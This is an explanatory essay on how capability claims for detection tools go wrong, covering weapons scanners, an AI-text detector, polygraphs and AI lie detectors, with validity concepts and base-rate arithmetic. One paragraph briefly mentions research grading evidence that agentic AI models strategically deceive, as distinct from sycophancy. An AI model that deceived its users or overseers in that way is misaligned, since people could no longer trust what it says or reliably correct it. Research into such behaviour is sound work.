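# Harms from AI capability claims that are believed despite low validity

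## What a capability claim is and what makes it valid

A capability claim is a statement that a tool or system can do a stated task, at a stated level, under stated conditions. Manufacturers make such claims about their products, expert witnesses about their methods, and AI developers about their models. Police forces, courts, employers and schools then act on the claims, often with no means of testing them. Some of the tools that institutions trusted in this way, including the polygraph ("lie detector") and microscopic hair comparison, could not do what people claimed. How far a tool's result deserves trust depends on its validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to the result.

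Evolv Technology, a US company, sells AI scanners that look for weapons on people entering a building. It claimed that the scanners could detect all weapons, and the BBC reported that thousands of American schools, hospitals and stadiums used them. In October 2022 the scanners at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity and got a 50% false alarm rate, according to a statement by the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), quoted by the news site PYMNTS. Evolv settled with the FTC in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC said the settlement would let certain schools cancel their contracts. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that many customers stayed and said they were highly satisfied.

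### The parts of a claim

The claim "detects all weapons" leaves out most of what a buyer would need to know. A full claim names the task, the level of performance, the conditions of use and the population, meaning the people, texts or objects the tool is used on. The population is strictly one of the conditions, but it deserves separate mention because people so often forget it. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, make a similar proposal for AI, that every evaluation should measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In their example, a company wants to know how often its search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use, but takes its sample from sessions in which testers were trying to provoke them. The estimate will be far too high, making the system look worse than it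 is.

Workado, an Arizona firm that sold a detector of AI-written text, made a capability claim that left out important details of the test behind it. Its advertisements promised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) alleges that the firm had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had trained it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They had posted their test results online, including the 98.3% figure, which was for academic text.

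This evidence supported only a narrow claim, that the model can tell human research abstracts from ChatGPT's with 98.3% accuracy. If the claim leaves out the population, it also covers blog posts and advertising copy, where the students' own best accuracy was 74.5%. If it leaves out the condition that ChatGPT wrote the machine half, it also covers text from Claude and Bard, for which Workado had run no tests. The task can also change, from detecting AI-written text to detecting cheating. The FTC worried about students wrongly accused of cheating, and even a correct flag on an essay does not show that its author broke a rule.

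The level of performance is perhaps the easiest part of a capability claim to get wrong, as the FTC did in its April 2025 press release. On non-academic text, the model caught 53.2% of the AI-generated passages. The press release gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said it did no better than a coin toss. But accuracy also counts correct answers on human text. If half the test passages were human and both figures came from the same run, an accuracy of 74.5% implies that the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human passages, whereas a coin toss would clear about half. The FTC had good grounds to say that Workado could not support its 98% claim, but its summary made the tool look weaker than the students' data did. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) did specify that the 53% applied to AI-generated text.

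Capability claims can fail in several ways. Some are false. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes ScaleFactor, a startup whose AI was supposed to replace accountants for small businesses while dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand. Other claims overstate a real capability. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do, but outside researchers found that this did not hold when they judged whole documents or had expert translators do the judging.

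An untested claim may turn out to be true, but it is still wrong to assert it before testing it. For this reason the final Workado order, as the FTC describes it, requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence when it makes a claim. Finally, people can apply a true claim to a use it does not cover. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists reviewed 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, all about specific incidents such as mock crimes. In those settings the test separated lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". The committee held that this result did not justifiably extend to employee screening, where there is no particular incident to ask about.

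### Reliability, validity and the thing measured

Professional standards for educational and psychological testing tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, defends this wording because it joins interpretation and use in a single idea. Some theorists object that what a score means and whether to act on it are different questions. That objection is reasonable in theory, but the joined definition is useful where institutions act on results, because a claim like "the polygraph is valid" is incomplete unless it specifies what the polygraph is valid for.

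Reliability is the consistency of results when someone repeats a test. The National Research Council illustrates it with airport X-ray machines. A machine is reliable if the same items show up on every pass of the same bag, and if different operators find the same items in the same image. It is accurate if operators can tell dangerous objects from harmless ones. A machine that made every hair dryer look like a pistol to every operator on every pass would be reliable but inaccurate. Lawyers use "reliability" differently, as does the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) counts accuracy as part of reliability.

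Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The National Research Council describes the polygraph as relying on a chain of steps: lying causes psychological arousal, this causes bodily arousal, the instrument records changes in skin, breath, heartbeat and blood pressure, and an examiner turns the recording into a verdict. Each link needs its own evidence. Because people become aroused for reasons other than lying, even a perfect recording would leave the verdict in doubt. Workado's detector had the same problem. The company advertised it as so good that it would flag human writing that "sounds robotic", which means it was measuring style but was sold as a test of authorship.

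Accurate predictions are not enough to make a claim valid either. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) imagine a hiring system that correctly forecasts how long employees stay in a job. An employer who reads a low forecast as a sign of laziness is making a claim the forecast does not support, because people also leave over bad conditions or better offers. If two explanations fit every observation equally well, deciding between them requires a different kind of evidence, not more of the same data.

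Their example of a sound construct is the detection of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs in the eye, and in a 2016 study an AI system showed high sensitivity and specificity against ophthalmologists' judgements. This supports the claim that the system can find the disease in photographs. Using it to guide referrals at a particular clinic would also require external validation, which means tests on new data or at a new site by people other than the developer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that evidence of construct validity is mostly missing for AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models.

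PCAST also distinguishes the validity of a method from the validity of its use in a given case. Foundational validity requires empirical studies showing that a method is repeatable (one examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. Validity as applied requires that the examiner can use the method reliably, did so in this case, and claims no more for the result than the studies support. DNA analysis of a sample from one person has foundational validity, but it can still lack validity as applied if the laboratory mixes up two tubes.

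When a method depends on an examiner's judgement, nobody can inspect its steps one by one. PCAST therefore asks for black-box studies, in which researchers give many examiners many samples whose true source the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. It does not accept long experience, certification or agreement among practitioners as a substitute for these studies.

### Counting errors

Each answer in such a study falls into one of four categories. The numbers below, for 1,000 pairs of samples, are invented, but they are based on two error rates that PCAST uses as illustrations.

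| | Test declares a match | Test declares no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Different sources | 40 (false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. The base rate is the share of true cases in the whole population tested, here 20%. Someone facing an accusation would care most about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 180 of 220, or about 82%, and it falls when the base rate falls, even if the test stays the same. A "50% false alarm rate" for a weapons scanner is ambiguous without a definition, because it could mean that the scanner flagged half of all unarmed visitors or that half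 of its alarms were false.

Small studies also add uncertainty. PCAST calculated that an examiner with no false positives in 25 trials might still have an actual false positive rate of about 1 in 9.

The rows of the table also depend on ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer, which can be surprisingly hard to establish. The US Department of Energy screened staff at its weapons laboratories for espionage and sabotage. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 reacted suspiciously on the polygraph and were then cleared after admitting minor security lapses. Officials told a National Research Council committee that the programme looked for serious breaches. On that definition, and assuming none of the 85 was hiding something worse, all of them were false positives. Some of the programme's representatives nevertheless cited the admissions as proof of high accuracy, which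 makes sense only if the target was any lapse at all. But the committee had heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one lapse. If so, many of the staff who passed were false negatives, and the test was not highly accurate on that definition either.

### Belief and validity

A capability claim can have low validity even when the method works to some extent. The polygraph does better than chance on specific incidents, and the Norwegian model was correct about three-quarters of the time on text it was never meant for. Rachel Greenstadt, a professor whom NYU quotes on Evolv's scanners, called the gains real but saw "a big gap between the promises and the reality". Users need to know the size of that gap, and people's confidence is a poor guide to it. PCAST cites an online experiment in which mock jurors estimated how often a qualified examiner would wrongly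 match samples from two people. Their estimates were 1 in 5.5 million for fingerprints and 1 in a million for both bitemarks and hair. PCAST judged fingerprint analysis foundationally valid, with an error rate nearer one in several hundred, and bitemark analysis far from valid.

Belief and validity can therefore combine in any of four ways. DNA analysis of single-source samples is both valid and believed, but it was believed before it was valid. In the late 1980s it was presented to courts as infallible, when laboratories still had no validated procedure for declaring a match, and a New York court excluded such evidence in 1989. Bitemark comparison has low validity, but the mock jurors believed in it anyway. People can also doubt a tool that has low validity. Congress sharply limited polygraph tests in employment in 1988, though federal agencies continued to screen their own staff with them.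 The National Academies attributed the limits largely to doubts about the tests' validity for screening.

Cases where people disbelieve a valid tool are harder to document, because an unused tool rarely prompts an inquiry. But anyone who knew the Norwegian model only from the coin-toss remark, for example, would have rejected it even for research abstracts, where it was right 98.3% of the time.

Belief in a capability claim has effects whether or not the claim is valid. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening might deter spies and prompt confessions because people believe in it. A tool's utility includes any benefit from using it, even one that comes only from belief, so utility is not evidence that the tool works as claimed.

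### How AI systems fail to work

Raji and colleagues classified the ways in which AI products fail to work. In their view, earlier research had acknowledged the problem but had rarely discussed its range systematically. They found that both critics and promoters of AI tended to assume that deployed systems work, and then argued about fairness, explanation or misuse. They called this the functionality assumption. Functionality was hard to define. "Fit for its intended use" fails because some intended uses are impossible, and "as good as the vendor says" fails because the vendor may have promised too little to solve the buyer's problem. "Meets the expectations of everyone affected" is too broad because it covers nearly all of AI ethics. They therefore started from failures, selecting 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and sorting them into ten types in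 four groups. The incidents came from a repository of more than 800, crowdsourced from journalism professionals.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring "criminality" from a face |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime from records that omit much of it |
| Engineering failures | Design | A voice check that marked 97% of UK English-language tests as suspicious |
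| | Implementation | An Idaho benefits formula whose builders had to discard two-thirds of their records |
| | Missing safety features | A smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that an accidental wave could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with what not to do |
| | Adversarial attacks | 3D-printed masks that fool face recognition |
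| | Unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's face searches |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | ScaleFactor's accounting "AI" |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | Amazon's face recognition, marketed to police at a lower confidence threshold than Amazon later said they needed |

Only the last group, communication failures, concerns the claim itself. The others explain why a claim might be untrue, and the paper notes that communication failures often accompany them. In the Amazon case, the omitted condition was the setting. The American Civil Liberties Union used the default and got 28 false matches between members of Congress and a set of mugshots, and Amazon replied that police should use a stricter setting.

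The taxonomy is limited because it is based on a sample made up entirely of failures. That sample cannot show how common failure is, so it does not by itself support the paper's opening statement that deployed AI systems "often do not work". The taxonomy also has no category for systems that can do more than people say. Raji and colleagues made their own capability claim, based on the systems of 2022, when they called fears of losing control of highly intelligent AI "extremely premature" and thought it uncontroversial that such concerns were far from being realised.

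Later work has filled some of the gaps. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) records a system's purpose separately from the technical cause of its failure, so that engineers can look up how similar products failed. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) reprints the Raji taxonomy and extends the concern to general-purpose AI, where representative tests are hard to design and some faults appear only in real use. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" that an institution would owe the people it judges. The institution would have to state the exact claim behind a decision, the evidence for it and its limits. If the evidence failed, it would have to narrow or withdraw the claim, or reconsider the decisions. The proposal builds on existing rules and guidance. The EU's AI Act already covers assumptions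 about what data measure, and voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST mentions construct validity by name.

Researchers now apply the same scrutiny to claims that AI is dangerous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies on whether they measure what they claim to. A study of strategic deception, for instance, must distinguish it from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and address the possibility that the model was merely following instructions or repeating something it had memorised. If such doubts are serious enough, the study gets the lowest of three grades, and its findings cannot support the claim.

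## Lie detection from bodies, faces and voices

A lie detector can measure something accurately and still fail to detect lies. The polygraph records bodily arousal, and its weak point is the inference from arousal to lying. Newer tools use cameras, microphones and machine learning instead of straps and cuffs, but most of them depend on a similar inference.

### From arousal to "deceptive"

John Larson, a police officer with a doctorate in physiology, built an early polygraph that recorded blood pressure, pulse and breathing. One of his protégés later sold a version that also detected sweat by measuring how well the skin conducts electricity. According to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020), most polygraph tests still have the same basic structure as Larson's. An examiner attaches the sensors and asks questions to see how the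 person's body normally behaves, while the machine draws each signal as a line. The examiner then looks for sudden rises or drops as the person answers questions about the suspected crime, and calls the person deceptive if those reactions stand out enough.

The choice of comparison matters a great deal. In the widely used control question technique, the examiner compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions, assuming that the other questions will trouble an honest person more. The less common concealed information test asks about details that only someone involved in the crime would recognise. Neither format gives the examiner a signal specific to lying. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two use the same bodily signals and differ only in the questions.

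For this reason the National Research Council committee considered the method inherently prone to error. Truthful people can also fear being called liars, or feel anxious about the test itself. The committee also cited evidence that truthful people may react in the way examiners expect of liars if they belong to a socially stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. If so, the test's mistakes will tend to fall on people already under suspicion, which is worse than if they fell at random.

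Emmanuel Mervilus, a New Jersey man accused of robbery in 2006, offered to take a polygraph to prove his innocence. His mother died days before police gave him the test, and he was distraught when he took it. He failed, but a polygraph chart cannot show how much of a person's reaction comes from grief. A jury convicted him, and another acquitted him at a retrial in 2013.

People also differ in how strongly their bodies react. The psychologist David Lykken reported that Bedouin tribesmen in the Negev desert reacted far less on the polygraph than Israeli Jews did (Federation of American Scientists, *David Lykken and the Polygraph*). Comparing each person's reactions with their own baseline should correct for some of this, though weak reactions leave the examiner less to compare. Liars can also interfere with the baseline, for example by biting their tongue or stepping on a tack.

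The committee expected better polygraph technique to bring only modest gains, because the body's reactions are themselves ambiguous. It thought computers might score the charts more accurately by using more of the recorded data, but in 2003 nobody had shown that they did.

### iBorderCtrl

iBorderCtrl, an EU research project with a €4.5 million grant, aimed to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at land borders. Travellers would answer questions on camera, software would score their faces for deception, and a border guard would interview the people it flagged. The project tested the system on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia.

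*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reconstructs from public documents how the deception detector worked. The software cut the video of each answer into one-second segments and turned each segment into 38 numbers. These numbers represented signals such as blinks of the left eye, head movements and reddening of the face, which the developers called "biomarkers of deceit". A neural network scored each segment as truthful or deceptive, and the system averaged the scores over the whole answer.

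To train and test the network, the developers filmed 32 people playing roles in a laboratory. Those in the deceptive role received a false identity and a short life story, and packed a suitcase with a prohibited item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions, including "What is in your case?" The developers knew which answers were false because they had assigned the lies, but neither the honest nor the deceptive participants had reasons to be afraid comparable to a real traveller's.

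On people it had not seen in training, the network was correct about 74% of the time for the deceptive role and 76% for the truthful one. These averages come from nine rounds with one person in each role, so from 18 people at most, and the results varied widely between rounds. The network's accuracy on the liar was 100% in five rounds and 10% in another. Its accuracy on the truthful person ranged from 38% to 100%.

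When the developers let the same people appear in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose to about 95%. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik rightly reject this as validation, because travellers at a border will be new to the system. They suspect that the network overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of its few participants instead of general signs of lying. All 86,586 training examples came from the same 32 people.

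Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also challenge the tool's underlying chain of assumptions, which is that facial movements reveal emotional states, that these states reveal lying, and that lying reveals guilt or risk. They found no support for this chain in the project's public documents, and they note that honest people also work at appearing honest in an interview with serious consequences. If 5% of travellers lied, which is their assumption, only about 14% of the people flagged would be liars, even if the reported accuracy held at a real border. A flag would have led to an interview, not a refusal, but the guards would have spent most of those interviews on honest people.

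They also object that the system's cameras recorded 30 frames per second, when researchers typically use 200 to capture micro-expressions, the fleeting facial movements that the psychologist Paul Ekman believed reveal hidden emotions. This criticism looks weaker, because Silent Talker, the company behind the detector, told MIT Technology Review that its software tracks all kinds of facial movement, not micro-expressions specifically. If that is right, the frame rate matters less.

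Jim O'Shea, one of the company's founders, said of the missing theory that "we don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one", because the AI would work out the patterns. A spokesperson mentioned further experiments on hundreds of people in total, but some were confidential, so outsiders cannot assess them. The European Commission promoted iBorderCtrl as a "success story" in 2018, but after protests from activists and politicians, its spokesperson described it as purely a research project.

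### EyeDetect

The Utah company Converus sells EyeDetect on the premise that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth and that the effort shows in the eyes. *No More Hiding Those Lyin' Eyes with EyeDetect*, a company press release on Police1, describes a test in which a person answers true/false questions on a computer while an infrared camera takes 60 measurements a second of pupil dilation, blinking and other eye movements. According to the release, algorithms analyse the data and score the person as credible or deceptive in under five minutes.

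Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told The Intercept that mental effort is at least an alternative to arousal as a sign of lying, but that lying does not always take more effort than telling the truth. Someone asked what they did exactly a year ago may find it easier to invent a story than to remember.

Researchers have used mock crimes so that they know who is guilty. In *Ocular-motor methods for detecting deception*, Patnaik (2013) assigned some subjects to be guilty and compared two ways of questioning them. Converus has cited studies with about 85% accuracy in samples of up to 150 people, and it claims 90% for a newer version that adds polygraph measures such as heart rate. Charles Honts, a psychologist on the company's advisory board, said in 2020 that he did not use EyeDetect, because the data were still limited and came mostly from one laboratory.

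A more recent result favours eye tracking, though in a different kind of test. *Does Eye Tracking Really Outperform the Polygraph?* (Ashcroft, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that gave the same participants two versions of the concealed information test, one using eye tracking and one using a polygraph. Eye tracking was right for 37 of 39 people and the polygraph for 30 of 34, a difference in accuracy that was not statistically significant. These results suggest that a camera may do about as well as sensors on the body. But the test is designed to detect whether someone recognises particular details, which is narrower than detecting lies. It also requires the examiner to know details of a crime that innocent people do not, and in general security screening there is usually no crime to take them from.

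The US government has tested EyeDetect too. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports that trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency had mixed results, and that the Pentagon then commissioned its own decision algorithm from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Texas A&M University later began another study with ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. As of 2025, no federal directive authorised eye measurements as evidence in security clearance decisions. Utah prosecutors have disputed the science in court, and KSL's *Can a test detect those lyin' eyes?* reports that a lawyer asked the state's supreme court to consider the issue.

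### Detectors trained on video, voice and text

Researchers who train detectors on video need clips that they can label as true or false, and each way of getting them has drawbacks. Dinges and colleagues tested their detector on five datasets. Four are public, and *SVC 2026* (2026), a competition for deception-detection software, uses those four for training.

| Dataset | Source of the truth labels | Main weakness |
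|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trials | Verdicts, and testimony that police had verified | Courts make mistakes, and there are only about 120 short clips |
| Box-of-Lies | A television game in which players describe an object truthfully or falsely | Most guests are actors, and the camera often cuts away |
| Bag-of-Lies | 35 people describing a photo, who chose whether to lie | No reward for lying |
| Miami University database | 80 people telling truths and lies about people they liked or disliked | Nobody can check what they really felt |
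| Rolling-dice experiment | A webcam that recorded both the roll and the claim | About 100 people, with at most €5 to gain |

Detectors do well on the courtroom clips. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 87.8% accuracy on them, compared with 62% for human observers. But when its developers trained the system on two other datasets and tested it on a third, accuracy averaged only 60.1%, up from 51.9% without their new components. *SVC 2025* (2025), the first round of the competition, had identified generalisation from one setting to another as an unsolved problem.

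The cues seem to change with the setting. In the courtroom clips, liars turned their heads away more, perhaps to avoid eye contact. Dinges and colleagues had also hoped to detect fake smiles from the muscles around the eyes, but the measurements differed between people and between datasets, not between true and false statements. Their micro-expression software was right about 80% of the time on familiar data and no better than guessing on new data, and they advise against using micro-expressions for now. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, the US airport security agency spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 on training staff to look for 94 signs, including micro-expressions, without first validating the method.

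Outscoring people can also be a weak test of a lie detector. On the Box-of-Lies dataset, a model that used hand-coded features scored 69%, against 55% for people watching the clips. But 65% of the answers in the dataset were lies, so a program that always answered "lie" would have scored nearly as well as the model.

Lie detection from text has been studied much more, and some of the evidence is favourable. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Older programs that counted single kinds of words were about 55% accurate, and people often do no better than chance. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) also cites evidence that automated methods can outperform human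 judges. These findings contradict the Skeptic article's headline that AI is no better than people at spotting a liar. Text analysis also avoids the polygraph's problem with arousal, because it uses cues such as how detailed a statement is.

Yet only 12.5% of the reports used statements that someone could fully verify. About a quarter inferred whether statements were true from indirect evidence, in some cases the opinions of human raters. A detector trained on such opinions could learn the raters' mistakes. Viewers of the Miami videos, for example, were less likely to believe people who seemed anxious, whether or not those people were lying.

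Fewer than a quarter of the models in the review were tested on a separate dataset, and their accuracy there was about five percentage points lower than in tests within one dataset. Accuracy differed more between settings, at an estimated 62% for in-person experiments, with a margin of error that included chance-level accuracy, and 80.5% for online experiments. A security interview is closer to an in-person experiment, but the studies most often examined fake online reviews.

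Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, since very different methods reach that range and large language models have not done better. This may be premature, because only 12 of the reports in their analysis of accuracy used such models, and the examples they name, including Llama-2 and GPT-4.5, are well behind the best current systems. Better models will not fix bad labels, but these data don't show how well they would do with accurate labels.

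Lie detection from voice has a worse record. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) reported that JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, called voice stress analysis "useless". Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried a voice-based lie detector for three years, spent £2.4 million and concluded in 2011 that it was not useful.

### Whether any correlation is enough

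Critics say that bodily changes do not correlate directly with truth-telling. Russ Warner of Converus told The Intercept that they misunderstand correlation, because without one no test could tell liars from truthful people at all. He argues that Converus's tool separates the two groups better than chance in tests, so its measurements must correlate with lying. That reasoning supports a correlation at least in those tests, but a buyer also needs to know whether the tool will detect lies where the buyer plans to use it.

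Warner is right about the correlation, which some criticism of lie detectors overlooks. Sophie van der Zee, a Rotterdam academic, told MIT Technology Review that there is "still no Pinocchio's nose" (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026), but a tool can be useful without a unique sign of lying, just as doctors use temperature to look for infection although fevers have other causes. O'Shea may also be right that a detector needs no theory of why it works, if enough good tests show that it does.

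The buyer's conclusion does not follow, because a correlation found in one group of people can be much weaker in another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of liars and 20% of honest volunteers in a laboratory show strong arousal. A tool that flags strong arousal as lying will be right 80% of the time. At a border, fear of being refused entry might produce strong arousal in 70% of honest travellers, while the figure for liars stays at 80%. The sensors work as well as before, and arousal still correlates with lying, but even if half of all travellers lied, the tool would be right only 55% of the time.

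A seller therefore has to show how strong the correlation is among people like those the buyer will test, including honest people who are frightened and liars who are trying to beat the test. Warner cited some evidence of this kind: a study of more than 300 people that found no significant difference in eye responses between laboratory and field subjects, and published results across ages, languages and cultures. This answers the critics better than his remark about correlation. But the absence of a significant difference does not prove that the responses were the same, and field studies of lie detection often have no independent way to establish who lied. Warner also said that Converus, whose case studies include marriage counselling, had not tested EyeDetect for every use.

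Sellers sometimes make stronger claims to customers than to critics. Discern Science sells a screening kiosk that analyses faces and voices. Judee Burgoon, a researcher at the company, told MIT Technology Review that such systems "cannot directly measure deceit", but on its website the company described its algorithms as "scientifically proven to detect deception". As of 2020, no independent group had replicated the company's claimed accuracy of about 85%.

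### The Pentagon's plans for the polygraph

The US Department of Defense wants to add AI to the polygraph. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government, has requested $30.3 million over five years, starting with $6.42 million in 2027. Congress had not approved the request when this was reported in September 2026. The programme, called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, would develop machine-learning scoring and "standoff sensing", which takes readings from the body without attaching a device. DCSA would use the tools to vet staff and detect insider threats.

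The department has already paid for prototypes. In 2023 it picked two companies, one that says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras and another that tracks head movement, skin temperature and pore activity in the face. JASON had judged that most such remote techniques, including thermal imaging and eye tracking, were unproven for detecting deception and that none were mature.

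DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* quotes an earlier call for proposals that asked for contactless sensors "validated against current CA [credibility assessment] measures". Such validation can show that a camera measures a pulse as well as a cuff does, but not that the pulse indicates lying. The call also required the whole system to perform better than current methods, which is a more useful requirement if the department has another way of knowing which examinees lied.

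The plans may once have been broader. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes declassified slides and earlier official statements indicating that, as of July, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When Sternstein asked about critics' concerns, DCSA replied that its active polygraph research did not include generative AI, large language models, facial expression coding, micro-expression analysis or vocal analysis, but that it would continue to monitor such technologies for possible later use.

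The statement, which Sternstein reported in October 2026, excludes some of the methods with the weakest support. It does not address the slides' other models, which researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language. It also does not rule out contactless sensors or machine scoring of the polygraph's usual signals. Machine scoring could still be more accurate than human examiners, as the National Research Council thought possible, but it would infer lying from the same ambiguous reactions.

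## Why a high accuracy figure can mislead in use

Even a lie detector much more accurate than the polygraph could be a poor way to find spies, because spies are rare. Tests also tend to do worse in ordinary use than in the studies that produced their accuracy figures. For both reasons, a test can be much less useful to a buyer than an honestly reported accuracy figure suggests.

### Rare cases

Three numbers determine the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are true cases:

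PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The first part is the share of all people tested who are true cases and get flagged. The part in square brackets adds the share whom the test flags wrongly. When true cases are rare, nearly everyone tested could be flagged wrongly, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

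The National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. The Council assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research gave reason to expect. The agency can choose the threshold, which is how strong the signs of deception must be before a person fails. The table shows the results of two thresholds and of clearing everyone without a test.

| | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Share of failures who are spies | Employees classified correctly |
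|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84% |
| High threshold | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Clear everyone | 0 of 10 | 0 | – | 99.9% |

With the low threshold, sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 16%. The probability that someone who fails is a spy is therefore 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5%. That is five times the probability for the average employee, but someone who fails is still almost certainly loyal.

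Most loyal employees pass at the high threshold, and an agency could truthfully say that it classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly. Yet it misses eight of the ten spies, and it would be right more often if it cleared everyone. Passing is also weak evidence of loyalty. Eight of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, so passing lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

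Some real programmes seem to have used high thresholds. The US Department of Defense reported that only 290 of 8,784 people, about 3%, reacted significantly or gave substantive information in one set of screening tests. The National Research Council inferred that most major security threats would have passed. It thought Robert Hanssen, who spied for 15 years while working for the FBI, could have taken three such tests in that time and still done considerable damage before being caught. Yet its conversations with officials at several agencies led it to believe that many of them regarded a pass as clearing a person of suspicion.

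If a test catches eight spies, half of the people who fail it will be spies only if it also fails just eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. That is a false positive rate of about 0.08%. The rate in the example is about 200 times as high.

A failed result on the same test is much more likely to be correct when true cases are common. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones fail at the low threshold, so about 83% of those who fail are guilty.

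The percentage of correct answers is a poor way to compare tests because it changes with both the threshold and the base rate. Examiners can also raise it by calling difficult cases inconclusive and leaving them out. The National Research Council found that the share of tests without a verdict ranged from 0 to 50% across nine data sets from the Defense Department's polygraph institute.

The committee instead used an accuracy index, which medical researchers call the area under the curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. An index of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest person. It is not the percentage of correct answers, though the two are easy to confuse. A test with an index of 0.90, as in the spy example,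 is right only about 82% of the time when its threshold makes it equally accurate for liars and honest people.

Raising a test's accuracy index reduces false positives, but usually by less than raising the base rate does. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing* gives the number of people wrongly flagged for each person correctly flagged. With sensitivity at 80% and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.90 reduces that number from 741 to 208. Raising the base rate to 1 in 10 then reduces it to 1.9. An agency might get closer to that rate by testing only people it already has some reason to suspect.

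### From studies to ordinary use

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy, of which 57 met its minimum standards and gave usable data. Those 57 provided 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations, and seven sets of field data, covering 582. The median accuracy index was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely between studies. In the laboratory, with thresholds set so that about 10% of honest people failed, the tests caught from 43% to 100% of the liars.

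The committee judged that studies of volunteers and studies of real suspects both almost certainly overestimated the polygraph's accuracy in practice, even for specific incidents. Their similar medians therefore don't establish that the polygraph works as well on real suspects as on volunteers.

Most of the laboratory subjects were students, military trainees or other volunteers, tested during or soon after a mock crime. The examiners and equipment were typically better than in the field. Real examinations vary more and have much higher stakes. Polygraph practitioners argue that higher stakes should make the test more accurate, because real liars have more to fear. The National Research Council cited two meta-analyses that found higher accuracy when subjects were more motivated, but it thought both were too limited to settle the matter. Higher stakes could also frighten honest people into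 reacting like liars.

The committee acknowledged that theory did not show whether laboratory conditions raise or lower accuracy. Its judgement relied heavily on an analogy with medical tests, which seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations. Developers tend to try them on clear-cut cases under ideal conditions, whereas doctors use them on patients who have milder disease or other illnesses, or who take medicines that interfere with the test. The analogy is reasonable but weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. The committee said it could not estimate the size of the error.

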